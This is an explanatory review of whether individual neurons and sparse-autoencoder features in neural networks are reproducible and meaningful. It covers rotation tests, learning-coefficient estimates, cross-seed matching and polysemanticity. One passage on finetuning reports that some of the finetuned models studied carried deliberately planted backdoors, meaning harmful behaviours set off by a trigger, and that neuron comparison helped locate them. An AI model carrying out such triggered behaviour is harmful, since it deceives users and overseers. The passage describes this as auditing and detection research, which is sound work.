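### Do the native axes carry more meaning than rotated ones?

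Rotation tests address this question more directly by comparing a layer's own axes with random ones, while preserving all the information in the layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early test on AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places. Earlier work had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. If that were right, a rotated layer should contain about as many interpretable units as the original.

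*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) examined the 256 units of a network's last convolutional layer. It compared the image regions that most strongly activated each unit with regions that people had labeled as objects, parts, textures and other concepts. A unit counted as a detector if its region and a concept's region overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area. After a random rotation, the layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations had smaller effects. A network could still classify images equally well from the rotated layer by undoing the rotation. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

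These results show that the neuron axes were special, but training may not be the only cause, because ReLU also singles out those axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) separates the activation function's axes from the standard coordinates. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the activations lined up with the activation function's axes and showed little sign of lining up with the standard coordinates. An architecture's bias towards certain axes can therefore outweigh any bias towards the standard coordinates.

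de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to the residual streams of 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either, so most of what the models share does not lie along their axes.

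The axes also matched linguistic properties slightly better than random directions did. The average gain in correlation ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly words evoke sights, sounds and other sensations. Depending on the property, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed a gain. De Varda and colleagues left out tokens with extremely large activations, which had inflated the results, so the most extreme outliers alone do not explain these gains.

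Training accounts for most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. Much of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. de Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible cause. A stream coordinate may also get its meaning from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it, since the activation function gives those neurons axes of their own. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

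### Measuring the learning coefficient during training

A Bayesian posterior also gives more weight to solutions with a low learning coefficient λ. This weighting cannot determine the axes of the residual stream, because two networks related by a rotation have the same λ. The rotation maps the low-loss region around one network onto the region around the other. Differences in λ can affect selection only between solutions that no such symmetry relates.

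Training a transformer is not Bayesian inference, but researchers can estimate λ for the weights it produces. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, start from the saved weights w* at some point in training. They repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the weights back towards w*. This produces a cloud of nearby settings, mostly with low loss, and the estimate is

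λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the cloud − loss at w*),

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the cloud favours low loss.

We can see why this measures λ by ignoring the pull towards w*. The cloud then has a density proportional to exp(−nβ × increase in loss). A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so it contributes ½ to the estimate. A direction with a fourth-power rise contributes ¼, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. In practice, the pull must be strong enough to give stable results, and the method applies a definition meant for minima to weights that are still changing.

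Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate of λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. In the next two stages it developed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help copy what came after it. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. The estimate changed as a recognisable mechanism developed, but this does not show that a preference for low λ caused the mechanism to develop.

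Later work applied such estimates to single components and to much larger models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* describes using them to track how attention heads specialise, and *From Global to Local* (2025) reports applications to language models with up to 100 million parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that by late 2026 researchers had applied these and related methods to language models with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion.

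Ji and colleagues also compared the geometry with a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, predicts closing brackets. By removing or altering parts of the model, they assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers. Removing the directions that recorded which brackets were open lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

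They then measured, at 154 points in training, how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each component's weights. Changes in this sensitivity had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Most of this agreement reflected a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own removal effect with the typical effect across all components. A count of the well-constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. But for the 26 components of the bracket mechanism, the correlation between this count and the removal effect was only 0.09.

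Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual estimator. The nearby settings it sampled moved each weight by several times its typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull determined the distribution of the samples instead of the loss. At this scale, a standard estimate of λ may therefore describe networks that behave differently from the trained one. Even a better estimate would measure how tightly the data constrain a component, not which feature it represents.

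### Removing free directions before interpreting a network

Free directions in weight space may obscure what a network computes, so one option is to remove them before interpreting the network. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed looking for a description of the network that is the same for all equivalent weights. They expected this description to have fewer interactions between its parts, which would make it easier to understand.

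A network's parameters can have freedom beyond the general symmetries of its architecture. One source is linear dependence among activations. If one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others on the training data, we can set its outgoing weights to zero and adjust those of the other two to compensate, without changing the network's output on that data. Another source is a similar dependence among the gradients that flow back to a layer, which arises when some changes in the layer's activations have no effect on the output.

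The third source is a bigger problem for interpreting single neurons. If two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same training inputs, we can mix them slightly without changing any output on the training data, as with the always-active neurons in the previous section. The data then fix the ReLU axes less firmly than we would expect from the architecture's symmetries.

Bushnaq and colleagues also define equivalence by comparing two networks' outputs input by input, with a small tolerance, because networks with the same average loss can make different mistakes. Twice the learning coefficient at that tolerance gives an effective number of parameters. This number can depend on the tolerance, and they leave open how to choose it.

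Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) ran the first practical test in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method first drops directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary, then drops those that hardly affect the next layer. It then rotates the remaining directions so that, ideally, each affects few directions in the next layer.

On small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images, the new directions interacted more sparsely than principal components in every layer and all five training runs. In each layer, a single direction was almost solely responsible for separating animals from vehicles, and the one in the final layer separated them nearly as well as the full model. Results on modular addition were mixed. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position, but most of the others examined had no clear interpretation. The directions were no easier to interpret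 than principal components, and their interactions were only slightly sparser, if at all. *The Local Interaction Basis* concludes that the method in its current form does not work for large language models.

This failure does not refute the general proposal, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. It therefore could not separate features in superposition even after removing every irrelevant direction. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a later method as directly inspired by research on such free directions. The later method does not require a direction to be free on all the data. It splits the weights into components and looks for ones that it can remove on some inputs without changing the output, so that each input needs only a few components.

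### Reproducible axes and features of the data

Every training run picks one of many equivalent networks, but a hidden unit in that network is reproducible only if runs from different seeds produce it too. Gaussian hidden units are not reproducible in this sense because their axes depend on the starting weights.

A unit that appears in every training run may still not match anything in the data, because the same optimiser or penalty can impose the same preference each time. In the four-unit Boltzmann machine, a penalty on absolute weights favoured "pair 1-2" just as strongly when the data came from the rival machine. Similarly, in Elhage and colleagues' transformer experiment, the shared rotation moved the outliers to different directions in the residual stream, although the training data and the model's performance were the same.

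Evidence about the data must come from comparing the network with something outside it, such as the linguistic properties that de Varda and colleagues used. Their optimal rotation matched those properties much better than the original axes did, and a single rotation worked about as well for all the properties together as separate rotations did for each. Most of the match they found therefore lies in directions that training did not align with individual coordinates.

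## Whether separately trained networks learn the same units

To apply the retraining test, researchers have to find a unit's counterpart in a network trained from different random weights. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so they look for a unit that behaves the same way.

### Matching units by their activations

The usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs, record every unit's activations, and calculate the correlation between each unit of network A and each unit of network B. Rescaling a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron doesn't affect the comparison. Flipping the sign of a neuron's activations flips the sign of its correlations, so for tanh or SwiGLU neurons it makes sense to compare the absolute values of the correlations.

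Suppose that each network has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A best-match score averages the highest correlation in each row. These are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.77, but A1 and A2 both have B1 as their best match. A one-to-one score uses each unit of B only once. Of the six possible pairings, A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3 has the highest total correlation, with an average of 0.67. If we count a unit as shared when its correlation with its match is above 0.7, two of A's three units are shared under best-match scoring but only one under one-to-one scoring.

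The best-match score also depends on which network we start from. The highest correlations in the columns are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, so the best matches for network B's units are weaker, on average, than those for A's.

Units in two networks can be paired one-to-one, or each unit can be matched to its closest counterpart even if another unit has the same match. The better rule depends on the question. If network A has two units for something that network B handles with one, both of A's units may roughly match B's unit, even though the networks do not have the same set of units. For larger layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possibility.

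High correlations alone do not show that two networks share units. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance. Two layers that contain the same information will also have correlated units, even if their axes differ. For example, if two uncorrelated units of equal variance in B match two units in A perfectly, rotating B's pair by 45° lowers the best correlations only from 1 to 0.71. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison after randomly rotating one network's layer, and count only the excess over this baseline as evidence that the networks share units.

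### Neurons across random seeds

An early study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), trained four image classifiers similar to AlexNet from different random initial weights, with accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. It then compared the units of two of them, layer by layer. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and 75% in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, gave similar matches.

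A unit without a match may still be a mixture of a few units in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit's activations from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. The predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty. They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but not the same axes within them. But they did not compare their correlations with those of rotated layers, so it is hard to tell how many of the matches depend on the axes.

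Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added such a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They recorded the activations of all MLP neurons in five versions of GPT-2, which differed only in random seed, on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated layer and averaged the results over the four models. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5.

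In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Because the score is an average over the four other models, a neuron can pass without having a match in all of them. For example, a neuron with an excess of 0.7 in three models and none in the fourth would pass. Such cases seem uncommon, since the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average among universal neurons in GPT-2 medium.

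The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and a lower one would count more neurons as matched. But the comparison favoured finding matches, because every run used the same architecture and training data, and several neurons could share the same best match. For most neurons in these models, we therefore cannot expect a close counterpart after retraining.

The universal neurons are also unusual in having large weights and negative biases and in being active on few inputs. Their pre-activation values are strongly skewed and heavy-tailed, while those of the other neurons look roughly Gaussian. This resembles the result from factor analysis that data can determine the axes of heavy-tailed factors but not those of Gaussian ones. The parallel is loose, since a GELU layer has preferred axes even when its inputs are Gaussian.

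*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss, so these easily matched neurons also matter for predictions.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Training a large language model five times is expensive, so studies at larger scale compare existing models instead. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, at sizes up to about 30 billion parameters. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries all the models shared.

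They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. In the three-unit example, this rule matches A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. A2 has no match because its most correlated neuron, B1, is more correlated with A1. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so its counts are not comparable with the 1.3% in GPT-2 medium, but they are useful for showing how the number of matches changes with size.

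The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. We would expect a model with 50 times as many neurons to have 7 to 15 times as many shared ones, so the fraction shared would fall to between a seventh and a third of its earlier value. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave similar exponents. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size, so having more candidates does not by itself explain the trend.

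Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature of rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. Let sᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network has a total budget for isolation proportional to its number of neurons N, and further isolation of an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. The best allocation maximises

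Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ proportional to N.

At the optimum, a small increase in isolation brings the same benefit for every feature that has any, so r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) is constant across those features. This gives 1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β, where r₀ is the rank at which isolation drops to zero. The sum of the sᵣ then grows as r₀^β. Since the budget grows as N, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to recur in another network grows at the same rate. The remaining neurons mix many features, and each network mixes them differently.

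The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. This is weak support for the explanation, because every exponent below 1 corresponds to some β. But the model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the others do not. In Pythia models, the outputs of shared neurons did concentrate on fewer tokens as size increased, and the outputs of the other neurons showed little selectivity at any size.

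Two neurons in Pythia-6.9B both seemed to respond to JavaScript, but only one had counterparts in another model family. When each was used to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages, the neuron with counterparts reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect score. The other reached 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection. This is a single pair, but it suggests using matches to choose which interpretations to trust.

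Models from different families differ in their training data and architecture as well as their seed. Looking for the same neuron across families is therefore a stricter test than looking for it across retrained copies of one model, and a neuron that fails the stricter test might still recur when the same model is retrained.

### Shared axes and shared spaces

Many studies of whether networks learn the same representations use scores that ignore individual units. Representational similarity analysis, for instance, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and checks whether the two sets of distances agree. Suppose a layer has two units and represents a picture of a cat as (3, 0) and a picture of a dog as (0, 3). Rotating the layer by 45° moves the pictures to (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). The distance between them is 4.24 before and after the rotation, so the analysis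 treats the two layers as identical, even though the first unit responded only to the cat before the rotation and responds to both pictures, with opposite signs, after it.

Two networks can therefore get a perfect score without having any units in common. The same is true of scores that measure how well a linear map predicts one layer from another, because the map can undo any rotation. Both kinds of score can show that the networks share a space, but not that their units lie along the same axes.

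In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams test between two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting weights. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the networks learn units that respond in similar ways. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they learn similar subspaces, but with arbitrarily rotated axes.

Their score extends one-to-one matching to layers of different sizes. If layer A has two units and layer B has three, each unit of A has a weight of ½ to distribute and each unit of B must receive ⅓. A1 might give ⅓ to B1 and its remaining ⅙ to B2. The score is the highest average correlation any such distribution achieves. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) notes that the score reduces to ordinary one-to-one matching when the layers are the same size.

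Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated the axes and recalculated the score. The original axes were aligned more than expected by chance across a range of architectures and training sets, which supports the convergent hypothesis. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla and co-authors extended this in 2026 to networks for vision and hearing and to the brain's sensory cortices, and found that their original axes also matched better than rotated ones.

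In the residual streams that de Varda and colleagues compared, the original axes matched only marginally better than rotated ones. The two hypotheses are ends of a scale, and these streams are much closer to the end where axes are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks force networks to share axes, but its results concern minimal solutions, and a large language model is not necessarily minimal.

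### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Two networks might represent the same features even if few of their neurons match. Suppose both networks use four independent features of equal variance. One network's neurons respond to f₁ + f₂ and f₃ + f₄, while the other's respond to f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₄. Every neuron then has a correlation of 0.5 with each neuron of the other network, although the features are identical. In real networks, each feature can have its own pattern across many neurons, and researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover these patterns.

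An SAE's encoder computes how active each learned feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the features' directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Some SAEs penalise total activity (an L1 penalty), and others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the k most active features. If these features were the true components of the network, retraining the SAE should find them again.

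Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a single MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is demanding but not unreasonable, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15.

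Only 42% of the features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Comparing more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. The fraction of shared features was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

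Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A description can therefore predict a feature's activity well even when a separately trained SAE does not learn that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

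They also warn that a shared seed can affect such comparisons. All the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that features can agree well between runs and that researchers should routinely report how well they do. They matched features one-to-one between runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions. This average reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M's residual stream.

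An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features recur. If half the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues give the number of pairs in several similarity ranges, and about 83% were above 0.58. The share above 0.7 must be lower, though it may well exceed 42%. Song and colleagues used smaller SAEs, looked only at the decoder, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features.

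Agreement was also higher for features that were active more often, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. A language model compared descriptions of matched features and rated their closeness of meaning out of 10. Pairs in the highest range of similarity scored 8.3, and pairs in the lowest range scored 1.7. A low cosine similarity therefore usually means that the SAEs have found features with different meanings.

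Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between separately trained SAEs with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Tuning may explain the difference, since Song and colleagues chose each type's settings for consistency.

### How an SAE adds its own ambiguity

The neurons in a trained network are fixed, apart from trivial choices such as their order. An SAE has its own weights and its own random start, so the activations of one fixed network may be compatible with several dictionaries (sets of learned directions). A feature attributed to a model might therefore disappear after retraining either the model or only the SAE.

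Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which a dictionary is unique. It applies when every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions, and no two different such sums give the same vector. With enough suitable data, the directions are then identifiable up to renumbering and rescaling, even if there are more of them than dimensions. However, the guarantee assumes a number of vectors equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features. For 16,384 features and k = 2, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁶ vectors, compared with the 500 million tokens in their experiment. Fewer may be enough in practice, but real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

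Song and colleagues used artificial data to test dictionaries of the wrong size. With twice as many learned features as true ones, the similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned directions matched the same true feature well, and different runs learned different sets of them. With a tenth as many learned features as true ones, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, and it may differ between common and rare features.

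Another kind of ambiguity arises when activations fill a region evenly instead of lying along distinct directions. Suppose part of a layer's activity is spread evenly over all directions in a plane. Three dictionary directions 120° apart can represent any point in the plane exactly, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60° gives an equally good dictionary, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. The dictionary, which is meant to replace the neurons, therefore has the same rotation problem as Gaussian hidden units.

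In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each SAE feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. They report that much of the disagreement between SAEs lies within subspaces that recur across training runs, even though the unstable features in those subspaces do not recur individually. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the units of image classifiers in 2015. Each unstable feature had only a weak effect on the model, which limits the damage from misreading one. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several seeds to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance.

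Pooling makes the procedure's output more reproducible, but where only the subspace is reproducible, the choice of axes within it is still a convention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds, describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition, and checking by intervention whether a feature has the effects its description implies.

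### Stability under further training

A less demanding test is whether a unit keeps its role when training continues from the same weights. Each neuron keeps its place in the network, so researchers can compare it with its earlier version without a matching procedure. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that over 80% of universal neurons at one checkpoint remained universal at later ones.

Finetuning is the case of most practical interest because developers usually adapt a pretrained model before releasing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron in the base model and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. Some of the models had deliberately planted flaws, such as backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that only a particular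 trigger sets off. The comparison helped to find the neurons behind these behaviours.

Passing this test is much weaker evidence than recurring across seeds. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them little, so a neuron whose role depended entirely on the original random start could keep that role. Units may also change if training goes on for long enough. In the Boltzmann machine trained on a ring of visible units, the hidden units' peaks kept their shape but drifted to new positions. Still, an auditor who has already interpreted the neurons of a base model doesn't have to start again with every finetuned version, even if a second pretraining run would have produced mostly different neurons.

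## What a single neuron means inside one fixed language model

An auditor who wants to know why a released model gave a certain answer has only one set of weights to examine, so it doesn't matter whether a retrained or equivalent network would contain the same neurons. The relevant test is the prediction test, which requires a description of a neuron to predict when the neuron will fire on new text and how the model's output will change if someone alters the neuron's activation. Several studies from 2026 suggest that many neurons in language models do well on this test, although for years most researchers expected them to fail it.

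### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to sparse autoencoders

According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists were discussing in the 1960s whether one neuron can have several meanings, and Hinton was considering possible causes in artificial networks by the early 1980s. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in trained image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, but Bau and colleagues' rotation tests later contradicted this.

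The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, which could explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things.

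Two neurons can store three features, for example, if the features' directions are 120° apart. To read out a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point in its direction and sets negative values to zero. The result is 1 if only that feature is present, and 0 if only one of the others is. When two features are present together, each reads as ½, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. The drawback is that each neuron responds to at least two of the three features.

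Polysemantic neurons don't require superposition, though. Rotating a layer in which each neuron represents one feature also makes the neurons respond to several.

Polysemanticity is also a different problem from non-identifiability. The "both on" unit in the small Boltzmann machine had a clear meaning but was not unique. The cat-and-car neuron seems to mix two unrelated things, yet other networks that compute the same function will generally contain it too.

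Single neurons looked even less promising in language models than in image models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers rated neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons and trained SAEs to find better units.

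### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons were poor units of analysis, a model should need many of them for even a simple task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. They measured the preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when all units are at their averages. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their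 averages. If this gives a difference of 0.2, the completeness score is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

Earlier circuit studies put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP layer as their baseline, since its coordinates are those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer instead and needed circuits about 100 times smaller. This bears on the rotation problem because single coordinates worked better as units where the activation function fixes the axes than where the architecture leaves them free to rotate.

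A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the given input, so that a single backward pass can score every neuron. With this method, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE features had no advantage in sparsity.

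Another experiment tested two-step reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects on the answer and sorted the 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they multiplied each group's activations by a constant, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

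Changing the activation of one neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. According to its description, this neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

This is good evidence about these neurons, because the experimenters altered the activations instead of only observing them. But the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions made sense. The group labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

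### What neurons respond to

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for polysemanticity. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, count each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole", so the arbitrary sign of a SwiGLU neuron doesn't affect the estimates. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

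Cammarata also reinterprets the classic examples. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round shapes push it in the negative direction. The "dog neurons" that seemed to store cars respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether they are dogs or cars.

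These readings are short and could be wrong, as the prediction test requires. However, an abstract enough shape can link almost any two pictures, so the best evidence for "V shape" would be correct predictions on images that nobody used to come up with it.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning spreads by small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the final list. Under superposition it would be, because the network could put any features together as long as they rarely occur at the same time.

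高 describes an experiment that tests the two explanations against each other. Cammarata shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable and covered broader categories, whereas under superposition we would expect unrelated features in the same neuron. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against superposition in that layer, but it may be an easy case, since curves at different angles are natural to merge.

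The 90% figure depends on what we count as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. The count also depends on whether we treat similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. The figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models, tools and criterion have all changed.

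A neuron with one main function may still be absent from a retrained model. In GPT-2 medium, only about 1.3% of neurons had close counterparts across models trained from other seeds. If the share were similar in a model where 90% of poles were clear, nearly all the clear neurons would be specific to one training run. Cammarata's estimate therefore bears on polysemanticity but not on whether neurons reappear after retraining.

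### What neurons add to the residual stream

We can't infer what a neuron does when active from the inputs that activate it, so *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by how their incoming and outgoing weights relate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets each neuron's output vector, the outgoing weights through which it writes to the residual stream.

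One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not include that name. The relevant activations are negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector, and an analyst who ignored the sign would get its effect backwards.

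Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and a different one in others. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

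The residual stream is much more crowded than the MLP layers. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, reasoning that compression is more necessary in the stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, the case for using SAEs is stronger for the stream than for the neurons.

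Even a fixed output vector may not have a fixed effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to do this, so a typical neuron may not behave the same way. But the results are a reason to test a neuron's effect at the strengths that occur in practice, alongside the other neurons active at the time.

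### Predicting activations from descriptions

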